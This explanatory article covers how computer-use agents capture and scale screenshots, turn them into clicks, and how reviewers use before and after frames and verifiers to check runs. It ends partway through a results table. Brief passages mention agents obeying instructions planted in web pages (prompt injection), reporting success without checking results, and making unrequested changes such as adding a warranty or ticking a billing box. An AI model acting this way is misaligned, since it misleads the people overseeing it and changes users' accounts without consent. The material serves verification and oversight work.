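# Screenshots in computer-use agents: how agents see the screen and what saved images show a reviewer

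## What is a computer-use agent, and what record does it leave?

A computer-use agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, with the same windows, menus and buttons that people use. Someone types a request in ordinary language, such as "fill in this expense form", and the agent opens the program, clicks, types and scrolls until it judges the job finished. Agents are attractive because they can operate the many programs that have no application programming interface (API), the connection through which one program sends commands to another.

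The model takes in text and images and returns text. A separate program, the harness, connects the model to the computer. The harness captures screenshots, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and assembles the model's next input. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. The computer may be the user's own laptop or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one.

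The person in charge of the run writes the request, may have to approve risky steps, and can review the record afterwards.

### From research benchmark to desktop app

Researchers tested computer-use agents before any were sold. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave models 369 tasks on a real operating system inside a virtual machine. Scripts inspected the machine after each attempt to check the result. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%. The models lacked knowledge of how applications work and were bad at grounding, which means turning an intended target, such as "the Save button", into a position on the screen. *Windows Agent Arena* extended the framework to Windows in September 2024.

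Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made the first commercial release on 22 October 2024, when it opened computer use to developers as a public beta. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, or 22.0% with more steps allowed, and called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone". On 23 January 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model that scored 38.1%. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes that model and Operator, the web-browsing service built around it. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 75%, above the human baseline, according to *Codex App Computer Use* (2026).

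In late 2026, developers can get computer use from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as a tool for building agents, and ordinary users can get it in finished desktop apps. Anthropic added it to its Mac app in March 2026 and to Windows on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, added a public preview to its Copilot assistant on 1 October. On 19 November, Friedman's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (2026) announced it for Google's Gemini app on the Mac.

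These apps depend on screenshots to different degrees. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude first tries a direct connection to a service such as Gmail, then a browser, and operates the desktop only as a last resort. GitHub's agent reads both an application's visual appearance and the text it exposes to accessibility software. Accounts of Codex, OpenAI's coding app, differ. *Codex App Computer Use* describes an agent that captures screenshots of a window and reasons about them, while MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* says that screenshots and clicks at coordinates are only its fallback. If MacStories is right, a saved screenshot shows what a person would have seen on the screen, but the model may have been working from something else.

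How closely users watch these agents has also changed. Operator had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email. The new Gemini feature runs in a background window while the user does something else, and shows a live preview in the chat, according to Engadget's *Google boosts Gemini's ability to do 'repetitive tasks' on its Mac app*. It still asks for approval of key actions, but a user busy in another window will mostly learn what the agent did from the record it leaves.

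### One run, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "Change my delivery address at the bookshop to 14 Mill Lane." The harness sends this request to the model. The model has no image of the screen yet, so its first reply is often just a request for a screenshot. The harness captures one and sends it to the model. The screenshot shows the bookshop's home page with the user signed in.

The model returns an action, which is a short piece of structured text. This one specifies a left click on the word "Account" and gives its position as two numbers, say 1180 and 64, which are the distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the image. The harness performs the click, waits briefly for the page to load, captures a new screenshot and sends it to the model. In four more turns, the agent opens the list of addresses, opens the form, fills it in and clicks Save.

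Real replies look much like this. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, the user asks for a picture of a cat. The sample reply contains a sentence saying that the model will open the browser, a left click at 512, 742, and a request for a new screenshot. The sample reply in Google's *Computer Use* similarly contains a sentence placing the search bar in the centre of the page, followed by an instruction to type there. Google's sample harness sends back the page's web address with the new screenshot. A model may also return several actions in one turn, called a batch action, and there may then be no screenshot between them.

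An agent may stop to ask the user before risky steps. A home address is contact information, which OpenAI's developer guide classes as sensitive data, and under the guide, typing such data into a form already counts as sharing it. The bookshop user named both the shop and the new address in the request, which plausibly gives the agent permission to type it in. It is less clear whether that permission covers clicking Save. The guide calls for confirmation right before an agent submits anything to a third party on the user's behalf, so a cautious developer would have the agent pause and ask before clicking.

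The loop ends when the model's reply contains no further action. The text of that reply is the final report, such as "I've changed your delivery address to 14 Mill Lane." A harness usually limits the number of steps as well. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds by default, and Xie and colleagues capped their agents at 15 steps in their experiments. If the limit isn't reached, the model determines when the run ends, and nothing in the basic loop checks whether the task is complete. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had worked without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and state what the image shows.

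### The run as a trajectory

The ordered record of one run is a trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as

(s0, a1, s1, a2, ..., aT, sT)

where each s is a screenshot, each a is an action such as a click or a burst of typing, and the number gives the position in the run. T is the total number of actions. The starting screenshot, s0, comes before any action, so a run with T actions has T + 1 screenshots. For the bookshop, T is 5:

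| Action | What the harness carries out | Screenshot afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | s0: the shop's home page |
| a1 | click on "Account" | s1: the account page |
| a2 | click on "Addresses" | s2: the old address, with an Edit button |
| a3 | click on "Edit" | s3: a form containing the old address |
| a4 | replace the text with "14 Mill Lane" | s4: the form with the new address |
| a5 | click on "Save" | s5: the new address and a notice that it has been saved |

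Every action has a before frame and an after frame, the screenshots on either side of it. For a5 these are s4 and s5. Every screenshot except the first and last is the after frame of one action and the before frame of the next, so s4 is also the after frame of a4. Runs can be far longer than this one. Rosset and colleagues say they range from a handful of steps for filling in a form to hundreds for work with many stages.

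Below, s stands for a screenshot, as it does in Rosset and colleagues' work. Much of the technical literature instead uses s for the *state* of the computer, meaning everything that is true of the machine at that moment, including files on the disk and programs with no window open. Xie and colleagues use it this way when they model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. An action turns one state into the next, and the agent gets only an observation of the new state, labelled o. That observation may be a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a structured text description of the controls on the screen), or both. In the convention used here, s5 is a picture of the bookshop's page. The picture is evidence of whether the shop's database holds the new address, which is a fact about the state.

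The notation also leaves out the user's request, which Rosset and colleagues' scheme treats as a goal separate from the trajectory. It has no place for any explanation the model wrote alongside a click either, so that has to be added to the record.

### What can be saved, and who saves it

At each step a harness can keep:

- The image. Xie and colleagues' screenshots take in the whole desktop, with the position and shape of the mouse pointer. A harness built for a browser may capture only the page.
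- The action and its details: the type of action, any text typed, and the coordinates. These last mean little without the image, and the size of image, that they refer to.
- A timestamp. Anthropic recommends sending one along with the screenshot. It is what allows a reviewer to tell a page that loaded at once from one that took half a minute.
- The written reasoning, meaning the text that the model produces about its task before or alongside an action. This can be one sentence or a long passage of thinking. The Claude models that work with Anthropic's newest computer-use tool leave the thinking out of their replies by default, and a developer who wants to see it has to ask for a summarised version.

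The agent gives its final report once, at the end of the run. The report is the most convenient part of the record to read, but it is easy to trust too much because it is the agent's own account of its work. Rosset and colleagues built a verifier (a person, model or program that judges whether a run did what was asked) that gave the screenshots precedence over anything the agent claimed.

A visual log is the set of saved screenshots from a run, matched to the actions between them. In a developer's own integration, the developer's software is responsible for capturing and storing the images. Anthropic states that screenshots, mouse actions and keyboard input stay in the developer's environment, and that it processes the images and action requests as they arrive. Separate retention rules cover those requests. OpenAI's developer loop also leaves capture to the developer's harness. Two companies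 running the same model may therefore have very different records. One may keep every image with its action and time, while another may keep only a text log of each action's type, parameters and result, like the sample in Anthropic's documentation. With only the text log, a reviewer can see that the agent clicked at 1180, 64, but may be unable to find out what was on the screen there.

In finished apps, by contrast, the vendor supplies the harness. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the user guide for the Codex app, says that the user's ChatGPT data controls apply to the screenshots the agent takes.

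### Three questions for a reviewer

Someone who opens the record of the bookshop run might want to know what happened, whether it was what the user wanted, or why the agent did it. These questions need different evidence, although people combine them when they ask "did it work?" The sections below address them in that order.

The images show most directly what happened. The form in s4 contains the new address, a5 is a click on Save, and s5 shows the address on the account page with a notice beside it. The sequence on the screen is clear enough, though a reviewer might still doubt whether the shop's server kept the change.

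Suppose the user wanted to redirect a book that was already in the post, but the shop applies a new address only to future orders. Every screenshot looks right, yet the parcel still goes to the old house. To judge whether the run gave the user what they wanted, a reviewer has to know something about the user that the request may not have stated. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they score that separately from how well the agent carried out its steps. An agent that finds the correct product but can't add it to the cart because the site requires a login gets full marks for execution, though the user has nothing. If an agent completes the purchase but adds a warranty that nobody requested, they count that as a failure even though the product is on its way.

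If the form had a box marked "use as billing address too" and the agent ticked it, the screenshots wouldn't establish why. The agent may have read the request as covering every address on the account, it may have ticked the box because forms like this usually come with it ticked, or it may have followed text on the page telling visitors to tick it. The last case would be a mild form of prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a page or document steer the model. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's. In all three cases, the click lands on the same spot and the after frame shows the same ticked box. The before frame would show the text if it was on the screen, but not whether the model acted on it.

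## How does a model turn a screenshot into a click?

The bookshop agent's first click went to position 1180, 64. To produce a click like this, the harness first captures the display and shrinks the image. The model's software divides the image into small squares and encodes each one as a token, the unit in which a language model processes its input. The model picks a target and writes its position as text. The harness then converts that position into the pixels of the real display and clicks there.

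A reviewer needs to know about these steps because the image in the log may not be the image that the model received.

### Capture and downscaling

Harnesses differ in what they capture. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes a problem that can occur when a harness captures only the web page. The operating system draws some dropdown menus outside the page, so these menus are missing from the screenshot even when they are open on the display. The agent then appears to be failing at the task, but the cause is the incomplete screenshot.

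Providers also limit the size of the images that their models process. Anthropic's sample code calculates how far to shrink a screenshot:

scale = min(1, L / long edge, √(P / total pixels))

L is the maximum length of the image's longer side, in pixels, and P is the maximum total number of pixels. The square root is there because halving both sides of an image leaves a quarter of the pixels. The 1 stops the harness from enlarging a small screenshot.

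For a 2560×1440 display, with L = 1568 and P = 1.15 million, the limit on the long side gives a scale of 1568/2560, or about 0.61. The display has 3,686,400 pixels, so the limit on total pixels gives a scale of √(1,150,000/3,686,400), or about 0.56. The harness uses the smaller scale and sends an image of about 1429×804. If the model returns a click at (715, 402), the middle of that image, the harness divides both numbers by the scale and clicks at about (1280, 720), the middle of the display. Without the division, it would click more than 500 pixels too far to the left. Macs with Retina displays can add another factor of two, because a screenshot there can have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for clicks.

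Those values of L and P suit older Claude models. Anthropic's *Vision* lists two tiers and gives the limit on the whole image in tokens, each covering 28×28 pixels. OpenAI's limit is higher.

| Models | Limits | 2560×1440 display | 3840×2160 (4K) display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,568 pixels on the long side; 1,568 tokens | shrinks to 1456×819 | shrinks to 1456×819 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels on the long side; 4,784 tokens | fits | shrinks to 2576×1449 |
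| OpenAI models at "original" detail | 10.24 million pixels | fits | fits |

The exact rule for the older models allows a slightly larger image than the formula (1456×819 against 1429×804). On the newer models, a screenshot of the 2560×1440 display just fits, since 92 squares across and 52 down use exactly the limit of 4,784 tokens. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives a limit of 30,000 squares of 32×32 pixels, which differs from the one in the table, but a 4K screenshot is well below both.

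A harness may still shrink its screenshots much further than it has to, because larger images use more tokens. For general desktop work Anthropic suggests 1024×768 or 1280×720, and OpenAI reports strong results at 1440×900 and 1600×900.

With Anthropic's earlier tool versions, the API shrank oversized screenshots without notifying the harness, which then applied the model's coordinates to the wrong image size. This fault was hard to spot, and Anthropic calls it the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The toolset dated August 2026 rejects an oversized screenshot, so the harness must shrink it first. The developer can still save the original and discard the smaller copy.

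### From image to coordinates

A 1280×720 screenshot becomes 46 × 26 = 1,196 Claude tokens, counting the partly filled squares at the right and bottom edges. The same input includes the user's request and the history of the run as text tokens. Anthropic advises developers to put the instruction before the screenshot and reports that this improves click accuracy.

In this basic arrangement, the model has to work out from the picture, without a list of buttons, that the word "Account" is a link and where the link is. It then writes the link's position as ordinary text. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a different model, GUI-Actor, that picks out squares of the image instead of writing coordinates. It does this through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input.

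Some models that write coordinates as numbers give them in pixels, while others use a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image. In *PointerBench*, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) told each general-purpose model to answer in the pixels of a 1024×768 image. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max mostly used the 0–1000 scale anyway, and scored 3.1% and 2.8%. When the researchers converted the answers to pixels, the scores rose to 78.1% and 55.4%, so most of the apparent failure came from the mismatch in units.

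The same ambiguity can affect a log. The entry "click 500, 500" means the centre of the screen on the 0–1000 scale, but in pixels on a 1280×720 screenshot it means a point left of the centre and well below it.

### Small targets and zoom

Shrinking an image removes detail. Anthropic gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display. When the screenshot is shrunk to 1280×720, a third of its original width and height, the checkbox is about 5 pixels wide and fills roughly 4% of the image area that one token covers. A tick inside it may be illegible. Even in the largest image that a newer Claude model accepts, the checkbox is only about 11 pixels wide.

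The zoom action recovers the detail. The model specifies the corners of a region, and the harness captures only that region at full resolution and returns it as another image. For example, a region a quarter of the width and a quarter of the height of the 1280×720 screenshot covers 960×540 pixels on the 4K display. That fits within the usual screenshot size, so the checkbox is again at least 16 pixels wide. The model must still give its click in the coordinates of the full screenshot, where the checkbox is 5 pixels wide, so it has to convert the position from the zoomed image. Zoom is on by default in Anthropic's current toolset but was off by default in the previous version.

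Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Lens*, measured how much enlarging parts of a screenshot can help. Their program lets the model choose a region, enlarges it, and repeats this until the model proposes a click. The model then checks the proposal against the instruction, and the program converts the position back to the original screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software on high-resolution screens, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 82.3%, and GPT-5.5's from 74.8% to 87.9%. The program also gave the model a list of the text and controls it had detected, with their positions, which may account for some of the gain. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 81.5% on the same benchmark for a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, also with zooming.

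### How often do clicks land?

PointerBench tests grounding on its own. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a screenshot with an instruction that already specifies the target, so the model has nothing to plan. These are the success rates of the three leading models Sacco and colleagues tested:

| Model | Spreadsheets | Text documents | Professional applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
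| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |

The models find spreadsheet cells and headers almost every time but do worse on thin or tiny targets. Fable 5 hit 78.1% of the handles for resizing a row, and no frontier model reached 50% at placing the text cursor immediately before, after or between words. In the professional applications, icons made up 38.0% of the examples and 57.3% of the failures.

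These numbers probably understate how well an agent performs in practice. The benchmark concentrates on difficult targets, and in a real run an agent can see in the next screenshot that it missed and try again. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results for the current version of OSWorld, lists Claude Fable 5 as completing 86.0% of tasks without an accessibility tree or code.

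A target's position matters as well as its size. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) pasted icons onto ten screenshots and moved them around a 40×40 grid, for 48,000 tests per model. All five of the openly available models they tested had "blind zones", regions where they missed the same icons more often. On real ScreenSpot-Pro examples, accuracy was on average 11.3 percentage points lower for targets inside a model's blind zones. Those regions might simply contain harder targets, so the researchers also shifted whole screenshots to move the targets. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points when a target moved into a blind zone, and by less than one point when it moved the same way without crossing a zone boundary. Gaps in training data are one plausible cause, since models trained without examples from a region developed similar weaknesses. It is not yet known whether the Claude and GPT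 models behind commercial products also have blind zones.

A stray click is therefore weak evidence of which target the model had selected. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) counted a miss as a grounding error only if the model's written reasoning identified the correct target. If the reasoning identified a different target, they attributed the miss to misreading the screen or misunderstanding the task. A reviewer who has only the screenshot and the coordinates can't tell these errors apart.

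### Batch actions

In the bookshop run, the harness sent a new screenshot after every action. A batch action for the address form might instead triple-click to select the old address, type "14 Mill Lane", click Save and request a screenshot. The harness carries out these steps in order and sends all the results back together.

Only two of the 17 actions in Anthropic's toolset, screenshot and zoom, have to return an image. For a click or typing, the harness can just return "OK". Batching is meant to save time and tokens by avoiding a round trip for every small step, and an image after each step would reduce that saving. Claude usually ends a batch with a screenshot, and if it doesn't, the harness can attach one to the last result. In OpenAI's loop, the harness runs the whole list of actions and then captures the screen once.

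The harness reports "OK" when it has performed a click, whether or not the click hit its target. If an action fails, for instance because its coordinates are outside the display, the harness stops and reports the remaining actions as skipped. But a click that lands just beside the address field raises no error, so the harness types the new address wherever the keyboard focus is and then clicks Save.

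Anthropic therefore recommends batches for actions that don't depend on seeing one another's results, such as filling in several fields, and advises against them while an agent is exploring or recovering from an error. A developer who wants a person to approve risky steps has to put the check before each action, because one batch can fill in a form and submit it. The batch for the address form would also leave the log without s4, the screenshot of the completed form before the agent saved it.

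### How old screenshots leave the context

A model's context is everything it receives with a request, including the earlier turns of the run. Anthropic says a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, though a full-size one on the newer models can use 4,784. Well under 100 screenshots can fill a context of 200,000 tokens.

The simplest remedy is for the harness to keep only recent images and replace the rest with a short note such as "[Image omitted]". With the settings Anthropic suggested in May 2026, the harness replaces the oldest 25 screenshots in one pass once it has more than 28. Removing one image per turn would cost more, because the API heavily discounts the part of a request that exactly repeats the beginning of the previous one, and each removal changes that beginning.

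On longer runs, a model can write a summary that replaces the whole history except a few recent screenshots. Anthropic's sample prompt for this summary requires the model to keep the user's instructions word for word, because an agent that loses them drifts from the task.

For its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic now warns developers against removing screenshots in the harness. Removing one invalidates all the thinking the model produced after it. A developer who must remove one can tell the API to discard the invalid thinking, and Claude then continues without it. Anthropic prefers that developers keep screenshots small and summarise the history before the run reaches its limits.

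Keeping old images in view can also do harm. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots of relevant steps from past runs as memory while it worked on OSWorld tasks. It misread the screen's state slightly less often (69.6%, down from 73.1%) but made grounding errors more often (36.1%, up from 27.5%). The researchers think the irrelevant parts of the extra images distracted it. These images came from other runs, so an agent's own recent screenshots may have a different effect.

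A reviewer looking at step 40 of a run can scroll back through every saved image, but the model at that step may have had only the last few screenshots and a summary. If the agent at step 40 overlooked a delivery charge shown at step 6, the charge may no longer have been in its context.

### Pixels, accessibility trees, page structure and code

Some agents receive structured text as well as screenshots, or instead of them. This text may be an accessibility tree, which comes from the interface that applications provide for screen readers, or the document object model (DOM), which is the browser's own description of a web page. With code-based control, the model writes short scripts to read or operate the page.

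| Input | What it exposes | What it hides or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | layout, colour, pictures and anything else drawn in the captured area | often, whether a control is enabled, which one has keyboard focus and what actions it supports |
| Accessibility tree | the role, name, value, state and available actions of each control | visual appearance, and any control that the application describes badly or not at all |
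| Page structure | the elements of a web page and their attributes, including some that never appear on the screen | visual appearance, and anything outside the page |
| Code | whatever a script asks for, as exact text | whatever the script doesn't ask for |

Playwright's *Snapshots*, part of the documentation for a browser-automation tool, gives the example of a to-do list whose snapshot shows a checkbox with the reference e10 beside the text "Buy groceries". The model ticks the box by naming e10 as the target, so it doesn't have to scale coordinates or click precisely on a small target. Scripts can get more information from the page. In Playwright's *Code Execution*, one script returns the page's title and another reads an element's internal label, "submit-button", which a person looking at the screen wouldn't normally see. Neither script returns an image. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*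 also lets Claude read and act on the page itself, and is separate from the desktop toolset.

Structured text tends to help when it is available. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in healthcare, found that agents given accessibility trees generally did better than agents given only screenshots, but that real deployments often lack them. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool that uses the accessibility tree first, then text recognised in the image, and finally the image itself. With it, the success rate of OpenAI's Codex on a set of Mac tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about ten percentage points where applications exposed useful accessibility information and under six where they didn't.

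The argument for using pixels is that every application has them. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering several operating systems, uses screenshots for its main experiments because they are available on all of its platforms, while accessibility information can be incomplete or missing. Remote desktops and drawing canvases, for example, may provide almost no information beyond the image.

*A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a test in which two agents failed on a flight-booking site where a privacy notice blocked the page. The agent using screenshots recognised the notice but kept clicking in the wrong place until it ran out of steps. The agent using a plain accessibility tree didn't recognise that the notice was blocking the page and tried to use the controls behind it.

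### Comparing the log with the model's input

Suppose a reviewer of the bookshop run opens a sharp 4K screenshot and sees a tick in the box marked "use as billing address too". If the harness saved the original but sent the model a 1280×720 copy, the box was about 5 pixels wide in that copy, and the tick may not have been legible. The reviewer therefore can't assume that the agent read the tick and ignored it. If the harness instead saves the small screenshots but not the zoom images, the reviewer has a less clear view of part of the screen than the model had.

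A model that works from structured input may not receive everything visible on the screen. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) describes a web agent whose harness cuts off the accessibility tree at a fixed number of tokens. A button beyond the cut-off would appear in a screenshot but not in the model's input. TACTILE gives the model a ranked shortlist of possible targets and keeps the complete observation in a separate file. Liu and colleagues log both, so a developer can tell whether a missing target was never detected or whether the tool left it off the shortlist.

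Anthropic suggests diagnosing failures by drawing the model's clicks on the screenshots. This works only if the coordinates and the image have the same scale. The click at (715, 402) appears far above and to the left of where the agent actually clicked if it is drawn on a saved 2560×1440 original.

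## What do before and after screenshots show together?

A reviewer who wants to know what the bookshop agent's click on Save did starts with the frames captured before and after it. The before frame, s4, shows the form with the new address typed in, the other buttons the agent could have clicked, and any warning on the page, such as a line saying that the change won't apply to orders already sent. It can't show what the click did. The after frame, s5, shows the visible result, the account page with "14 Mill Lane" and a notice. But s5 alone doesn't show that anything changed, because the page might look much the same if the customer had entered that address last week.

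A reviewer can see a change only by comparing two screenshots, and the right two depend on which change the reviewer is checking. Comparing s4 with s5 shows the effect of the click. To see how the whole run affected the saved address, it is better to start from s2 than from s4, because s2 shows the old address on the account and s4 shows only what the agent had typed.

Comparing frames step by step can also reveal an error that the end result hides. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built simulated phone apps from recordings of real ones. In Meituan, a Chinese delivery app, the first tap on "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation box and leaves the setting unchanged. A simulated copy that the researchers made with a rival method switched the setting off at that first tap. The copy still passed a check of the setting's final value, so the error is visible only in the screens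 before and after the tap.

### Five outcomes of one click on "Save"

In the simplest case, s5 shows the new address and the notice. The reviewer may conclude that the site accepted the form and now displays the new address, but not that the shop's server will still have it tomorrow. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a similarly strict verifier, which labels a step "succeeded" only if the after frame shows the expected outcome or other evidence proves it. It would probably label the click on Save "progressed" if the click had opened an "Are you sure?" box, and "pending" if the page were still loading. The verifier's instructions rule out indirect signs of success, such as an icon showing that a program is running.

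If s5 instead looks identical to s4, the click may have missed the button, the button may have been inactive, the page may not have responded yet, or the save may have worked without changing the screen. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) point out in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, a test of how well models understand changes on a desktop, that a save can leave every visible pixel unchanged, and that a saved and an unsaved file may differ by one character in the title bar. The reviewer can conclude only that no effect was visible when the harness captured s5. EchoPath's verifier labels an unchanged screen "blocked", which is sensible for an agent deciding whether to carry on, but a reviewer who used the same rule would count a successful save that left the screen unchanged as a failure. People also take actions that have no effect. In recordings of people successfully completing tasks in phone apps, Wang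 and colleagues classed 2.6% of 16,472 frames as such interactions.

If the agent changes the wrong control, the form may stay open with the box marked "use as billing address too" now ticked. The reviewer can conclude that the box responded, but there is no sign of a save. As with any stray click, the pair doesn't show which control the model was aiming at. It is harder to tell what happened if the form closes and the old address is still there. The agent may have clicked Cancel, or it may have clicked Save and the site rejected the change. The position of the click on s4 would show which button it clicked.

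The click may also do more than the user asked. In this version, s5 shows the new delivery address, but the billing address has changed too. The reviewer can conclude that the run made an unrequested change, but needs earlier frames to find the step responsible. If the box is already ticked in s4, the click on Save only submitted it. Frames before s4 show whether the agent ticked the box or the form opened with it ticked. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes checks for a running agent that separately test, after an action, whether the action had a visible effect and whether anything unexpected changed. Both are true here, so a verifier that checked only for a visible effect would miss the problem.

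Finally, s5 may differ from s4 for reasons unrelated to the click. Some changes are easy to discount, such as a new time on the clock or an email notification, but others look exactly like success. Suppose the form saves automatically a few seconds after someone stops typing, and the notice appears just after the agent clicks Save. The agent could have missed the button and still produced the same pair of screenshots. The reviewer can conclude that the notice appeared between the two captures, but not that the click caused it.

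Pairs of before and after screenshots often don't clearly match one action. Pillai and colleagues recorded people doing office work on Linux and extracted 2,732 pairs, each with one action between the frames. Human reviewers kept only 1,550 (57%), discarding pairs in which the after frame didn't clearly reflect the action and pairs that more than one action could explain. The researchers then asked eight models to identify the action from the two images. The best overall, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.96 for recognising clicks and 0.75 for drags, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It named the exact keys for only 46.4% of keyboard commands. A reviewer with a visual log has an easier job because the harness has recorded the action, but these results are a good reason to save that record with the images.

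### Which frame is which?

The five readings above all assume that the reviewer knows which frame came first. The numbering used here puts s5 after a5, but datasets differ. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that works with runs from several sources, and its settings must specify for each dataset whether frame i comes before or after action i. In OSReward, a collection of runs with human verdicts, frame i comes before action i.

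Under OSReward's convention, the image filed with the bookshop's fifth action would be s4, the completed form. A reviewer who took it for the after frame would think that clicking Save had done nothing. A reviewer who made the opposite mistake and took s5 for the before frame would think that the address was already in place and the click was unnecessary. A dataset that stores only before frames also needs a final image to show the result of the last action.

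If the labels are lost, the images may not be enough to restore the order. Pillai and colleagues gave the models three shuffled screenshots from one recording, taken seconds or minutes apart. There are six possible orders, and the best model found the right one 65.1% of the time. Two of the weaker models often repeated the order they were given, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their errors.

An "after" label also needs to say how long after the action the screenshot was taken, because the delay varies widely. Pillai and colleagues allowed one second for the action, then took the next frame. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, waited three seconds to allow for slow changes such as a link opening. *MolmoWeb* (2026) describes a project that told people recording web tasks to wait until each page had loaded. If a shop's website takes two seconds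 to respond to a click on Save, the click will seem to have failed in a frame taken after one second, but a frame taken after three seconds will show that it worked.

Choosing the before frame can also be difficult. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a program that turns video tutorials into training examples for agents. The last video frame before a click may be a poor choice because the control may already have disappeared, as a menu item can when someone selects it. The cursor may also be resting on the target, which reveals the answer the model is supposed to learn. The program therefore searches backwards for a suitable frame and flags the step for checking if it finds none.

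In an agent's log, the "before" image is usually the screenshot the model received. The screen may have changed by the time the harness clicks, and *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* includes a check that compares that screenshot with the screen at the time of the click. A log that keeps both images has to distinguish the one the model saw from the one that shows what was there to be clicked.

The same problem arises when a log uses one screenshot twice, as the bookshop log does with s4. This works only if nothing changed between the two actions. If a "session expired" box appeared while the model was producing its reply, it would be absent from s4 and present in s5, and would look like a result of clicking Save. The harness could avoid this by capturing a fresh frame just before each action, though this would produce more images. A batch action makes the interval between screenshots even longer.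 The pair around a batch that fills in and saves the address form shows the combined effect of its actions, and the reviewer can't tell from the images alone which action caused each change.

### Attested and asserted evidence

The timing of a frame also determines what it can prove. Sun and colleagues divide evidence into attested and asserted. Attested evidence is an observation of the resulting state, such as an after frame, the contents of a file or a database record. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed, such as its final report. A before frame also counts as asserted when someone offers it as proof of the outcome. In s4, the form contains "14 Mill Lane", which proves only that the agent was ready to save, though a hurried reviewer could take it as proof that the new address was saved.

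The class therefore depends on both the claim and the image. Because s4 is also the after frame of a4, it is attested evidence that the form contained the new address after the agent typed it. The same image is asserted evidence for the claim that the shop saved the address.

VeriCUA's verifier breaks a task into requirements and marks each one as met, unmet or unknown. It can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but it needs attested evidence to mark a requirement as met. To mark one as unmet, it needs separate checks that agree, so one frame without a notice wouldn't be enough. If the bookshop log ended at s4, the requirement "the account shows the new address" would remain unknown, however confident the agent's report was.

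These rules fail if the frames are mislabeled. If a dataset's before frames enter the verifier as after frames, the verifier treats s4 as attested evidence of a save that may never have happened, and will probably report a false positive. Even a correctly labeled after frame shows only the screen, so VeriCUA also reads files and databases where it has access to them.

### Marking, cropping and comparing

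A log entry such as "click at 1180, 64" is hard to interpret, so the most basic aid is to draw the click on the before screenshot. Wang and colleagues store two images for each recorded step: the original screenshot and a copy with clicks, typed text and drag paths drawn on it. The original is still needed because a marker can cover the control it points to.

Cropping makes small controls easier to check. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* describes cropping the image to the area around the action point so that a model can check whether the intended control is still there. A crop of the after screenshot can show whether a checkbox is now ticked. But a crop around the Save button would leave out a notice at the top of the page, so the crop has to accompany the full image.

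A program can also compare the two frames pixel by pixel. This finds small changes that people and models overlook, but it doesn't explain them, and scrolling can make most of the page count as changed. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) combined pixel comparison with written descriptions. They worked with agents in which one component plans, another acts, and a third compares the screens to judge whether each action worked. They traced 61 of 223 failed runs on OSWorld to a wrong judgement by the third component, which misidentified what had changed in 43 runs and drew the wrong conclusion from a correctly identified change in the other 18.

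One method uses a program to find the pixels that differ, group neighbouring ones, and draw numbered red boxes around them on both screenshots. A blue circle on the before screenshot marks the click. A model then describes the change in each box and labels it as relevant or as noise, such as a change in the clock. At this stage the model receives the type and coordinates of the action but not its purpose, so that it describes what happened rather than what should have happened. The program removes the boxes labelled as noise. The model then receives the intended action and judges whether it succeeded.

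Ma and colleagues tested the parts separately by measuring how many OSWorld tasks an agent completed with each version:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 44.83% |
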